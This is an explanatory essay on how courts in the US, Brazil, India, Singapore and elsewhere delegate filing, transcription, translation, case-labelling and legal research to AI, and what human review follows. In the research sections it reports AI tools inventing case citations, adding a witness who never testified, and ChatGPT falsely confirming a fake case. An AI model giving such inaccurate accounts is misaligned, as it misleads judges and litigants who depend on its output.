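# Which judicial tasks courts have handed to AI, in what order, and with what human review

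## The idea that courts hand over work step by step

Courts in many countries now delegate work to software. Delegation here means giving a program work that a judge or court officer used to do, whether or not a person checks the result. Some programs transcribe hearings or sort incoming documents, others summarise case files or draft text for a judge, and in some debt cases a program issues a binding order that no judge has read.

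Many people believe that courts delegate clerical work to AI first, then research and drafting, then recommendations, and finally decisions. This stepwise thesis is reassuring because, if it is true, the public will have plenty of notice before software decides anyone's case. The thesis needs to be stated more precisely before it can be tested against the evidence.

### What a court does with a case

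A plumber, for example, might file a claim against a customer who never paid a 2,000-euro bill for fitting a boiler. Court staff would register the claim, check that the form was complete and the fee paid, assign the case to a judge and send the claim to the customer with a deadline for a reply.

If the customer admits the debt or lets the deadline pass, the case is undisputed. Many countries have a fast procedure for such claims, called the order for payment, in which the debtor is ordered to pay if they do not object in time, and nobody weighs any evidence. If the customer does object, say because the boiler leaks, both sides send in written arguments and documents and the court holds a hearing, with witnesses, perhaps an interpreter, and someone to keep the record. The judge decides what happened and how the law applies, then writes a judgment with reasons. The losing side can usually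 appeal within a fixed time to a higher court, which often looks only for errors. A criminal case follows similar steps, but a judge may also have to decide whether the defendant waits for trial in jail and, after a conviction, what the sentence should be.

Registering, scheduling, transcribing and interpreting are clerical in the sense that they settle nothing between the parties, however much skill they take. Reading the file, building a chronology, finding the relevant statutes and writing up a result the judge has already chosen are preparatory. In larger courts, law clerks and staff attorneys (lawyers the court employs) do much of this work. The decisive tasks are deciding whether to believe a witness, applying the law and setting the sum or the sentence. These categories overlap, since a clerk who rejects a filing as late may have ended the case, and a summary that omits the customer's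 photograph of the leak partly decides it.

### Who holds the thesis

The fullest version of this idea is a thought experiment by an American law professor, *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019). It starts with courtroom interpreting, because good interpreters are scarce and expensive and few people would object to a machine that did the job as well. Next comes software that writes briefs, the written arguments lawyers submit, which businesses would buy to cut their legal bills. Courts could then cheaply adapt that software to work as a staff attorney. In version 1.0, the judge decides the outcome and the program writes the opinion. In version 2.0, the program writes the most persuasive opinion it can for every plausible outcome and gives the judge the one it scores highest, so the judge now receives a proposed outcome. Software that helps to weigh testimony follows. AI takes over the judge's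 own job only after that, in a step called the AI Promotion.

The idea is modeled on the law firm, where partners review every draft by a junior lawyer until they make the junior a partner and mostly stop. Volokh describes this as a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation and sees no reason to treat software differently. He argues that a court may as well let the program decide if judges hardly ever revise its drafts and a panel of evaluators finds its opinions persuasive at least as often as those of average human judges. The evaluators would not know which opinions came from the machine. On this argument, keeping a human as the final decision-maker could even do harm by bringing prejudices back in.

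A low rate of revision is weak evidence of quality, though, because judges may leave a draft alone out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Nearly all the evidence of quality therefore comes from the blind panel. Volokh also says that the argument proceeds in steps because its conclusion is counterintuitive, so the order, from the least controversial use to the most, is partly a way of presenting the argument. Court administrators may buy software for other reasons. Volokh even expects one exception to the order. Private arbitration, where the parties can agree to let a machine decide, could try out AI deciders long before the public would accept them in court.

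Sourdin, in *Judge v Robot?* (2018), sorts technology by its effect on the justice system. Supportive technology informs and advises people, replacement technology takes over something people used to do, and disruptive technology changes how judges work and can lead to very different forms of justice. These categories don't quite form a sequence of steps in handing over judicial work. A video hearing can count as replacement because it stands in for the courtroom, yet the judge still decides everything. Sourdin instead orders the change by type of case, claiming that software will at first affect mainly lower-level decisions and that in simple matters people may end up with only an appeal or review role.

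Volokh orders the kinds of work within a case, from interpreting up to judging, while Sourdin orders the kinds of case, from minor to serious. The two orders can diverge, since a court might let software decide a plumber's small claim outright while none of its judges uses software to summarise the file in a murder case.

*AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026), a speech by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, begins with tasks "at the edges" of a case, such as summarising documents, early legal research, checking the grammar of a draft judgment and case management. Briggs expects a flood of claims because chatbots let people without lawyers draft passable ones at almost no cost, and he thinks help at the edges will not raise the courts' output nearly enough. He treats whether to let software decide cases as a question for the public. He guesses that the average taxpayer would accept a robot's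 ruling on a second-hand kettle but would want a human where liberty, a home or access to children is at stake.

In *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026), speaking as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, thinks it inevitable that AI will become the decision-maker "in some fields in some places", perhaps starting with largely formulaic work such as assessing injury damages or valuing shares. He opposes imposing such decisions on parties who have not consented, but in an April speech reported by Local Government Lawyer he also predicted that consent in routine cases "will rapidly become automatic". He finds it hard to say where assistance ends, because a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to get through will approve them under pressure of time and money. This is a bigger problem for the idea that courts hand over work step by step. If he is right,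 a court can move from recommendation to decision without new software or an announcement, and nobody could date the change.

Some courts have also adopted the order as a rule of conduct. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes New York's court policy as letting judges delegate drafting but not judgment, and as treating translation and transcription tools as less sensitive than drafting tools. Scottish Legal News reported in October 2026 that the judiciary of England and Wales will likewise allow AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decision-making.

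*The Order of Work*, a proposal by Schlegel, a Louisiana appellate judge, would build the sequence into the software for each case. Programs first check a filing for deadlines, page limits and accurate citations. The system then stops until a clerk or staff member confirms that they have considered the pleadings and finished a first analysis. That unlocks tools for timelines, summaries and a neutral memo. The drafting tools stay locked until the judge has set a direction, and no step lets the software decide the case. Rules and designs like these are good evidence of what courts intend but rather poor evidence of the order in which they have bought tools.

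### The task and the degree of automation

Accounts of this kind tend to run together which piece of work the software does and how much of it the software does alone. General research on automation keeps them apart. It splits any decision into four stages (information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and decision implementation) and gives each stage its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the plumber's case, with a leaking boiler in dispute, it works out like this:

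| Stage | The work | Software helps | Software acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting the bill, the messages, the photographs and the relevant law | A clerk runs a search and picks from the results | The program assembles the file and nobody looks for what it missed |
| Information analysis | Working out whether the boiler leaked and what follows in law | The program lists contradictions between the two accounts and the judge weighs them | The program's assessment stands as the court's finding |
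| Decision selection | Choosing who wins and how much | The program proposes 1,400 euros and the judge accepts or changes it | The program fixes the sum |
| Decision implementation | Writing, signing and sending the judgment | The program drafts and the judge edits | The program issues the judgment |

A court can be at a different level of automation in each row. For example, it could fully automate sending judgments while a judge decides each outcome unaided. The stages follow the order of a case and don't rank tasks by seriousness. Implementation comes last, but much of it is clerical, and a fully automatic search that misses the photograph may harm the customer more than a proposed sum that a careful judge reads and corrects.

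*Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), a study of imagined future uses of generative AI in legal conflicts, also found that the degree of automation varied considerably for the same task. For adjudication, some scenarios had software giving judges an overview of the case, and others had an AI judge issuing binding rulings. The legal scholar Datzov distinguishes AI-Assisted, AI-Led and AI-Automated judges in *AI Jurisprudence* (2024) and argues that where AI can replace a judge depends on the particular responsibility and the type of case. This account treats the task, the degree of automation and the type of case separately, which a single sequence of steps cannot do.

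### Kinds of software, kinds of review, stages of adoption

Rule-based automation applies conditions written in advance and does not learn from data. For example, a system might issue an order if the claimant has paid the fee, the deadline has passed and no objection has arrived. Sourdin describes online dispute systems of this sort, which ask interview-style questions and follow a decision tree to an answer.

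A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. Sourdin gives the example of a program that found patterns in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and predicted outcomes with 79 per cent accuracy on average. Such a program may do badly on a case unlike any in its data. A large language model (LLM) is a learned model that produces text. Courts use LLMs to summarise, translate, search and draft.

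This difference matters for the stepwise thesis because a task's technical difficulty does not match its place in the hierarchy of judicial tasks. Producing a usable transcript of a noisy hearing takes a sophisticated learned model, whereas issuing a payment order against a debtor who has not responded takes only software that checks a few conditions and prints the order. A court could therefore automate binding decisions, supposedly the last step, with some of its simplest software.

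Prior review means that a person checks the machine's output before it takes effect. Under review on objection, a person looks at the case only if a party objects or appeals. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes court designs that match the two, one in which software works for a judge as a kind of career law clerk, and another in which software handles low-level cases and a human hears the appeals. A court can also combine them by giving the human who hears the appeal an AI assistant. An automated order is a binding court order that software issues with no individual assessment by a judge or court officer, so the only human review available is review on objection. The party has to ask for that review, and a customer who never opens the letter gets none.

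Finally, deciding what counts as delegation requires separating announcements, pilots and routine use. An announcement is a stated plan with no tool in operation. In February 2017, for example, the British government set out plans for automatic online convictions with a standard penalty, but the bill behind them fell that April, according to Sourdin. A pilot is a trial limited to certain courts, cases or a set period. In routine use, courts regularly put ordinary cases through the tool.

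Official labels are an unreliable guide to when courts start using a system routinely. Briggs describes how the rules for an electronic filing system in London began in 2015 as a "pilot" practice direction, spread to more courts as the system grew, and stayed in force for almost ten years. Relying on the label would have dated routine use a decade late.

### Three predictions

Put in a form that evidence could contradict, the stepwise thesis comes to this:

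1. Within one court system, clerical tools come into routine use before tools that decide. A court system in which software issued binding orders before any software sorted, transcribed or translated would refute it.

2. Courts skip no step. The counterexample would be a court system where software decides some class of cases although judges there have never routinely used it for research, drafting or recommendations.

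3. Human review thins only at the later steps. This fails if courts let transcripts, translations or the sorting of filings take effect unchecked while they still insist on prior review of drafts and recommendations.

The prediction about review is the weakest, and the thesis's supporters give reasons to doubt it. Volokh's first step is live interpretation, where nobody can check a sentence before the witness hears it. A policy that ranks transcription as less sensitive than drafting also encourages lighter checks on transcripts. A defender could reply that courts review less where mistakes do little harm, but then review would depend on the stakes, and a court could remove the judge from a small debt claim from the start.

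The comparison has to stay within one court system, because transcription in one country and automated orders in another don't show a sequence. It also has to include rule-based software, because the definition of delegation depends on who did the work before, not on how the program works. Excluding such software would remove most automated payment orders from the record and make the thesis much easier to defend. Uneven news coverage biases the record against the thesis. Clerical tools tend to get little attention, while anything resembling a robot judge makes the news, so the earliest recorded date for a clerical tool may well be later than the true one.

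## Transcribing, translating and sorting cases

### Checking a filing and putting it on the docket

Most US state courts now take filings electronically, but someone still has to check each one, give it a code and copy its details into the court's case management system. In a 2025 survey of 443 judges and court staff, reported by LawNext, respondents rated data entry the most error-prone task in their courts by a wide margin, and 68 per cent of courts were short of staff. Courts therefore have a practical reason to automate this step early, whether or not it is safe to delegate.

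Tarrant County, Texas, uses software from Tyler Technologies to process court filings. eFileTexas' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a slide deck for the state's Judicial Council, describes five programs. The first watches the queue for new envelopes (submissions that may each hold several filings) and locks them. The second downloads the document and uses a learned model to identify its type. The third uses written validation rules to compare the details the filer typed in with the text of the document. The fourth accepts, rejects or returns the envelope, and the fifth enters the filing on the docket, the running record of the case.

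*Improving document processing with automation*, a case study by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), describes a Texas project in which the software was about 60 per cent accurate at first. Staff reviewed its decisions and sent back corrections, and accuracy rose to almost 95 per cent, which NCSC rates above human performance. After that, staff spent less and less time checking. According to Smart Cities Connect, staff in Charlotte County, Florida, review only doubtful filings, and the software learns from their changes, presumably including any mistakes.

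In its first year or so in Tarrant County's three courts at law, the software handled 18,358 filings, about a fifth of the total and more than any clerk in the office. It returned 220, or 1.2 per cent, to the filer. That figure excludes filings the software accepted under the wrong code, so it isn't an error rate.

Most figures on time saved come from the companies selling the software. Court Tech Bulletin (2017) relayed early test results from Okaloosa County, Florida, where a program took about two minutes to enter a filing and a clerk took seven. The Tarrant slides report that Palm Beach County saves $1.9 million a year and processes over 40 per cent of filings without staff. The highest share is in Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control*, which reports that 93 per cent of processing involves no staff across two courts in Fulton County, Georgia, on nearly 12,000 documents a month.

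If the Fulton number is right, a clerical task now gets almost no prior human review. That would refute the prediction about review only if the same courts still check drafts.

According to the UNC School of Government's records guidance (2025), the case category in North Carolina determines which types of party staff can enter and may set off automated workflows. A wrong code can therefore affect later steps in a case. The state's courts had over 2,100 automated routines running when they finished installing their new system, and the UNC School of Government (2026) counted more than 600 additions this year. Some sorting also affects what people must pay and their access to court. Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) lists the review of indigency applications among the office's uses of AI. In these applications, people ask the clerk to recognise that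 they are too poor to pay. Florida law has the clerk compare the form with fixed criteria, and an applicant whom the clerk turns down can ask a judge to review the decision.

The party usually has to notice the error. Texas's civil rules soften the consequences by treating a document as filed when the party transmits it. A clerk there can't refuse it for a formatting fault and can only set a deadline for a corrected version. A miscoded filing that the software accepted is harder to spot, because the filer gets the same confirmation as for a correctly coded one.

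### The price of checking everything

Texas publishes enough data to estimate how much time a full check would take. The eFileTexas slides report 9.4 million envelopes a year and an average clerk review time of 2.15 minutes. If the software handled every envelope with 95 per cent accuracy, as in the NCSC case study, it would mislabel 470,000 a year.

Reading all 9.4 million envelopes at 2.15 minutes each would take about 337,000 hours. At 2,080 paid hours a year, that is the work of 162 full-time clerks, who would cost $8.1 million at the $50,000 salary the vendor assumes in its estimates. Texas already spends the time of just over 161 clerks on this job, so a check that took as long as the original work would save nothing.

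A court could instead check only the filings for which the software reports the lowest confidence. The middle row of the table is based on a guess, made for illustration, that the lowest-confidence fifth of envelopes contains 80 per cent of the errors.

| What clerks read | Envelopes read | Full-time clerks | Cost a year | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | $0 | 470,000 |
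| The least certain fifth | 1.88 million | 32 | $1.6 million | 94,000 |
| Everything | 9.4 million | 162 | $8.1 million | 0, if clerks never slip |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one costs another $6.5 million and finds 94,000 more errors, at about $69 each. Few clerks' offices would pay that to fix a code, though a litigant who missed a hearing because of a wrong one might think it worth the money. Even the zero is optimistic, because clerks won't catch every mistake the software makes. If 95 per cent accuracy really beats human performance, clerks working alone get more than one envelope in twenty wrong. A quicker check would cost less but would presumably catch fewer errors.

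### Scheduling

Courts have largely handed scheduling to ordinary calendar software, which 83 per cent of courts in the LawNext survey had. Staff resolve clashes, and a party who can't attend asks the court for another date.

Brazil has gone further in combining clerical work with drafting. Barroso and Mello (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, describe Gabinete do Juízo, a tool from the national judicial council that manages hearing calendars, suggests the next procedural step and relevant precedents, and drafts decisions. (Barroso is a former president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court.) Judges who use the tool get clerical and drafting help at the same time, so courts have little chance to adopt one before the other.

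Individual users also don't seem to start with clerical tasks. In a 2026 survey of US state courts, NCSC's *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment* found that judges and staff use AI mainly for drafting, editing and research. This is only moderate evidence, because some respondents may not think of a docketing program as AI.

### Speech and language

India's Supreme Court has used a machine translation tool, SUVAS, since 2019 to translate its judgments into Hindi and other Indian languages, and human translators correct the drafts. An error in a translated judgment misleads readers, but the English text still governs. Translating in the courtroom is riskier because people act on the translation immediately.

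The Intermediate People's Court in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, is piloting a system that transcribes speech, translates it live and translates documents. China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025), summarising a report from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, presents the system as a way to let ethnic minority litigants use their own languages, and partly as a response to a shortage of ethnic minority judges. The article gives no error rate and doesn't mention anyone correcting the output. The shortage also makes errors hard to catch, because a judge who doesn't speak Uyghur can't tell when the software has mistranslated an answer.

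Dictation needs much less extra checking than other transcription, because the judge who spoke the words also reads the text before signing it. India's Digital Courts 2.1, a case management platform, helps judges dictate orders and judgments and can translate them. A minister told parliament in July 2026 that the platform was still in pilot, as was a separate research assistant for judges, according to *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026).

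Testimony has no such safeguard, because the witness speaks but someone else keeps the record. Kerala's High Court told the state's trial courts to take down witness testimony with a speech-to-text tool, Adalat AI, from November 2025. This counts as routine use because the instruction covers ordinary cases. India's national platform was still in pilot eight months later.

In the plumber example, a witness says "I never told him it was fixed" and the software drops the "never". The judge or a typist skims the text on a screen, and the court puts it in the file. The judge who writes the decision, and any appeal court, will probably work from that text rather than the recording.

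Indian criminal procedure has long required the court to read the record back to the witness and correct it if necessary. If the record is in a language the witness doesn't understand, someone must interpret it for them. But if the witness disputes a passage, the judge may leave it unchanged and attach a note of the objection. This safeguard against errors was designed for human scribes and works just as well for software, provided that courts actually read the record aloud.

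US federal courts put more of the burden on the parties. A certified transcript counts as correct until someone shows otherwise. A party who thinks it is wrong has to take the dispute to the trial court, which decides what happened and amends the record. In practice, the party must notice the error and have a recording or a good memory to rely on.

A mistranslation by software is worse than a transcription error in one respect, because the witness may answer a question that nobody asked, and even a flawless transcript of the translation preserves the mistake. To catch it, someone who speaks both languages has to object on the spot, or the court has to keep the original audio and pay a human interpreter to check it.

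### Taking names out of judgments

The last clerical task is preparing decisions for publication after a case is over. At the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, a machine-learning model marks names and other identifying details, and staff correct the marking before the decisions are published online.

If a judgment mentions a private person ten times and the software misses one mention in a hundred, roughly one judgment in ten will still contain a name. The person can ask the court to hide it, but by then search engines and legal databases may have copied the page. If the software removes too much, readers may no longer be able to follow who did what to whom. Removing names doesn't affect who won, so it is the most purely clerical of these tasks, but a person still checks the result before publication.

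### How a label can end an appeal

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of Brazil, China and the United States, divides sorting between court management and core judicial functions. It counts routing cases as court management, but it puts triage, spotting repetitive legal issues and classifying documents among the core judicial functions, alongside drafting. The best test of this division is VICTOR, which labels appeals to Brazil's Supreme Federal Court by legal theme.

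The court takes an appeal only if its constitutional question matters beyond the parties, a condition Brazilians call general repercussion. It assigns each such question a numbered theme, and its ruling on the theme governs every other case that raises the question. The numbers had reached 1457 by May 2026, according to a bulletin from TRF2, one of the federal appeal courts.

VICTOR is a learned model that the court began building with the University of Brasília in late 2017. An early version sorted the documents within a file, such as judgments and appeals, and four lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand to train and test it, as *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (2018) describes. Many were poor scans with stamps, stains and handwriting. The theme labels are the part that matters to the parties, and they work like this:

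1. An appeal enters the court's digital system. VICTOR converts scanned pages to text, separates the documents and immediately suggests a theme.

2. An analyst on the court's staff decides whether the appeal really fits. The court also built a system of forms in which staff record any defects and the theme, and the software then generates a draft order.

3. The consequence depends on the state of the theme. If the court has already set a binding precedent, the appeal goes back to the lower court as inadmissible. If the question is still pending, the case can sit suspended for years, a delay that led some of the justices to propose giving such themes priority, as reported in Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do STF sugerem priorizar julgamento de casos com repercussão geral* (2026).

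4. The lower court applies the theme. If its own ruling agrees with the precedent, it refuses the appeal.

So a label can determine whether the country's highest court ever considers a case. If the label is wrong, a taxpayer's appeal that raises a new question could be returned under a theme that the court decided against taxpayers years ago.

The party can contest this, but mostly in the court that has just ruled against them. The Supreme Federal Court generally does not allow appeals against the order returning a file, because it considers that the order decides nothing by itself. Once the lower court refuses the appeal because of a theme, the party can bring an internal appeal to a panel of that same court, as an electoral ruling in a collection from TRE-SE, the electoral court of Sergipe state, confirms. The rules of the STJ, the Superior Court of Justice, exclude the usual further appeal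 to the Supreme Federal Court in this situation. If the internal appeal fails, the party's only remaining option is a narrow complaint to the Supreme Federal Court that the lower court misapplied the higher court's precedent.

These remedies all let a party challenge the theme, but none lets the party see or challenge VICTOR's suggestion. The national judicial council's Resolution 615 of 2025 lists contestability, the chance to question and revise what an AI system produces, among its principles. But it leaves judges free to decide whether to mention AI in a ruling, and Barroso and Mello note that the council has no authority over the Supreme Federal Court, which has adopted similar standards voluntarily.

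Almost everything public about VICTOR's accuracy comes from one master's student, Coelho (2025), who questioned the court for *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*. The court replied in June 2025 that VICTOR is fully deployed and gets about 90 per cent right on the themes with the most new appeals. At that rate, it would suggest the wrong theme for about 100 of every 1,000 such appeals. If analysts caught 90 of those errors, ten appeals would still carry the wrong theme.

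The 90 per cent accuracy figure may be too high. The court said that the legal specialists who use the tool judge its accuracy. If they see its suggestion before making up their own minds, the figure partly measures how often they accept the suggestion, and automation bias would raise the figure.

Coelho's main complaint is secrecy. The court stores VICTOR's inferences but publishes no report on VICTOR's errors, on the grounds that the software only makes suggestions and analysts supervise it. He asks who checks the analysts, and points out that two appeals on the same question could have different outcomes if one is mislabeled and nobody notices. His complaint seems right, and the analysts' supervision is a weak reason not to publish, because the share of suggestions they reject would show whether they are checking.

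He also worries that VICTOR automatically stops suggesting themes that rarely come up, so a case on a rare theme might get through the filter. That risk looks smaller, since the analyst is supposed to compare each appeal with the existing themes. But an analyst used to getting suggestions might check less carefully when none appears.

His doubt about speed involves the same trade-off as the Texas example. The court saves little reading if an analyst properly reads every appeal to confirm the theme, so large savings would probably mean less careful confirmation. The court gave him no figure for time saved, saying only that the suggestion appears as soon as the appeal is in the system. It did claim that labelling was better and more consistent.

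VictorIA, which the court launched in 2023, extends this to groups of cases by gathering similar appeals so that the justices can judge one and send the others back. Salomão, Tauk and colleagues (2023), in *Inteligência Artificial*, found that by September 2022 state courts had classifiers in production for the subject of a case, urgent interim orders and free legal aid. Most were from the state court of Rondônia, which also had a summariser and a text generator for judges in production.

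VICTOR's document splitting is clerical, but its theme labels are recommendations with prior review, on a question that often ends the case. This fits poorly with the stepwise thesis, because VICTOR, launched in 2018, was the court's first AI system, and MarIA, the court's tool for writing summaries, arrived only in 2024. In the thesis's defense, the analyst keeps the decision, and VICTOR's clerical functions arrived at the same time as the labels. Still, a court that followed the supposed order would have started with the summaries.

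## Reading the file and finding the law

Once staff have registered a case, someone has to read the file and look up the law, and courts and individual judges now use LLMs for parts of this work. The evidence on these uses is better than for clerical tools because it includes a random-sample survey of judges and a large randomised trial.

### How an assistant gets through a file

An LLM can take in only so much text at once. JudgeGPT, an assistant for Pakistan's trial judges (unrelated to the comparative paper of the same name), has a limit of 128,000 tokens, or word fragments. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, put that at roughly 250 pages, including the recent conversation. Newer models accept more, but a big commercial case can still be too long. A common workaround is to split the file into pieces, summarise each piece and then summarise the summaries.

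Each pass can lose information. The plumber's customer may have mentioned the leak only once, in the middle of forty messages about appointment times. If the first pass reduces those messages to "the parties arranged several visits", the second pass can't include the leak. The program can also add false information, because an LLM writes text that is likely given what came before, and likely text isn't always true. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a US judge who had heard from a colleague about a transcript summary that included a witness who never testified.

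To build a chronology, the program finds dates and the events attached to them, converts relative dates such as "last Friday" into calendar dates, merges entries that seem to describe the same event, and sorts the entries by date. It may mistake the date of a letter for the date of the event the letter describes. It may also merge a plumber's two repair visits into one, which matters if the parties dispute whether he came back.

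Tan Ken Hwee, the Singapore judiciary's chief transformation and innovation officer, described a case with 850 volumes of documents and argued that even an 85 per cent accurate timeline would be very useful. Blavatnik School of Government's *Singapore* (2026) quotes his reason, which is that the parties can correct the mistakes. On a timeline of 400 events, 85 per cent accuracy would leave 60 wrong or missing. The parties can correct those only if they see the timeline, or if the judge asks about the entries in open court, as Tan suggests.

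For legal research, JudgeGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database and gives the results to the model before it answers. The database holds 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, which Mehmood and colleagues split into passages of about 1,000 tokens. When a judge asks a question, the program turns it into search terms, ranks the passages by the words they share with those terms and adds the top ten to the judge's prompt. The model writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can click to read the source passages.

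A search based on shared words may miss a judgment about a "defective water heater" when the judge asks about a leaking boiler. The ten passages may include a lawyer's argument but leave out the paragraph where the court rejected it. The judgments run only to 2024, so they don't show whether a higher court has since overturned a precedent. JudgeGPT's built-in instructions tell the model to cite only the cases supplied to it, but the model also draws on its general training, so it may still invent a case.

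A judge in the American survey described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Jaitley and colleagues think legal publishers' products can reduce this problem because they search real cases, but that it is harder to stop them from misdescribing what a real case decided.

A judge can catch an invented case in about a minute by looking it up, but catching an omission requires reading the file or redoing the search.

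### What US federal judges use AI for

In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, emailed a survey to a stratified random sample of 502 judges from a list of 1,738 active federal judges. The sample included about 29 per cent each of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who responded, 61.6 per cent had used at least one of the AI tools listed in the survey in their work, but only 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily.

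The question about tasks had 110 answers, and judges could choose more than one task. The table below uses the paper's figures, plus two from LawNext for summaries and timelines. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for all federal judges, which accounts only for sampling error.

| Task | Judges out of 110 | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% | 22–39% |
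| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% | 10–23% |
| Summarising text or audio | 8 | 7.3% | 4–14% |
| Timelines or chronologies | 6 | 5.5% | 3–11% |
| Managing files, administration, transcription | 5 | 4.5% | 2–10% |
| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% | 2–10% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 2 | 1.8% | 0.5–6.4% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% | 0.5–6.4% |

The 1.8 per cent is two judges. Among all 1,738 judges, the number could be anywhere from about 9 to about 110. Research is clearly more common than drafting orders, since the two ranges are far apart. But two ticks are weak evidence of whether judges let AI make decisions. The survey didn't explain what "make decisions" meant, and fifteen respondents ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after saying earlier that they did, so those two ticks could easily be mistakes.

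The ranges are also reliable only if the 390 judges who didn't respond resemble the 112 who did. Response rates varied from 33.7 per cent for bankruptcy judges to 11.8 per cent for appeals judges (six respondents), and bankruptcy judges use AI more often than district judges. Correcting for these differences by weighting each group by its true size lowers weekly or daily use only slightly, from 22.4 per cent to about 22.1.

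Who chose to answer within each group is a bigger problem. Judges who like AI may have been keener to reply, or judges who use it quietly may have preferred not to say so, even in confidence. The share of users in the whole sample could be anywhere from about 14 per cent, if none of the non-responders used AI, to about 91 per cent, if they all did. The true share is presumably far from both extremes, but the paper's 9-point margin of error doesn't cover this uncertainty.

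Judges also reported a higher rate of AI use for legal research among their staff (39.8 per cent) than for themselves. Some admitted that they didn't know what their clerks were doing. One in five judges formally prohibits AI in chambers, and about one in four has no official policy.

The table is weak evidence against the stepwise thesis. Six times as many judges use AI for research as for administration and transcription, but federal judges have staff who do most of the filing and transcribing.

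Unlike this survey, NCSC's *Judicial Use of Generative AI* covers only judges who use the technology, so it can't show how common AI use is. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, the researchers interviewed 13 federal and state judges in 10 states whom they had identified as early adopters. These judges mostly use AI to plan training events, work on speeches and write up meeting notes. Some also use it to summarise long filings, look for questions to ask at oral argument, or draft opinions after deciding the case themselves.

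Several of the early adopters avoid AI for legal research because checking the results took as much time as the tool saved. Legal research was the most common use in the random sample, and the difference may be due to the products the judges used. More judges in the random sample had used the AI features in Westlaw, a legal database, than ChatGPT (38.4 per cent against 28.6), and checking a case is quicker when the database already holds it.

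Multiple judges told NCSC that they treat AI like an intern and ask it only questions they roughly know the answer to. This should let them catch most fabrications, but it doesn't help them find law they don't already know about, which is a large part of the reason for doing research.

### Judges who started on their own

Some judges began using LLMs before their courts provided any. In a speech reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Justice Shah, then on Pakistan's Supreme Court, mentioned a Colombian judge who announced in 2023 having consulted ChatGPT when drafting a ruling, and appeals judges in Washington, DC, who cited ChatGPT in their opinions. In Florida, magistrate judge Anthony Porcelli used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

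AI's reading of the records came close to deciding a South African case in August 2026. The bank Absa wanted to repossess a Mercedes from a customer, Masina, whose account was 98,204 rand in arrears. Masina argued that the bank had never credited his manual payments. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Judge Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to reconcile Masina's payment records with the bank's ledger. The reconciliation showed that the bank had credited the payments, and the judge ordered him to return the car.

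Of the four stages of a decision, this reconciliation belongs to information analysis, and it concerned a point central to the defence. The judge disclosed in the judgment that ChatGPT had been used, and reported checking the reconciliation and finding it accurate. Reconciling payments is easy to check, because each payment either appears in the ledger or doesn't. With the disclosure, Masina also knows where to look if he thinks the result is wrong. Without it, he would have had no reason to suspect that software had done the sums.

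Using AI to check citations is unreliable. In January 2025 the South African judge Bezuidenhout found that only two of the nine cases cited in an application existed. As an experiment, the judge entered one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT, which wrongly confirmed that the case was real and relevant. In a later case, Judge Opperman distinguished between AI as an assistant and AI as "decision-maker or verifier of last instance". According to Mawson's article, the judiciary's own AI policy was still in draft in October 2026.

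None of these judges needed a procurement decision or a pilot to start using LLMs. A record that includes only official systems will therefore date the use of LLMs for research too late, by an unknown amount, because undisclosed use isn't recorded. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, also found that judges, practitioners and people without lawyers in England and Wales increasingly use ChatGPT and Claude informally.

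### Tools that courts have chosen

Singapore's small claims tribunals routinely use these tools, and adopted them in the order that the stepwise thesis predicts. The tribunals hear claims of up to S$30,000 and don't allow lawyers. Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* gives most of the dates. Translation of court notices into Chinese, Malay and Tamil started in December 2024, and in March 2025 the court extended it to every document the parties file. Magistrates got case summaries in September 2025. The parties got them on 2 December, according to Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025).

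The summaries set out each side's case, the evidence and the issues in dispute. The judiciary describes extensive testing but gives no accuracy figures. *Judge, AI*, an article from the Singapore law firm TSMP, describes a "traffic-light" model in which translation and summaries are green, meaning purely assistive, and amber uses need closer human oversight. Green seems too lenient for a summary that the magistrate reads before the hearing. Giving the parties the summaries too is a simple and sensible safeguard because they know better than anyone what is missing, though someone without a lawyer may not realise which omissions matter.

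In England, the government announced in June 2026 that judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, would get AI assistants. The Ministry of Justice plans to test tools that summarise documents, research precedents, manage case files and identify cases that are ready for trial, Scottish Legal News reported. It will test them in "highly controlled" settings before any wider rollout, and says AI will play no part in judicial decisions. The announcement included no test results, so ministers' claim that the tools could save thousands of hours is a forecast.

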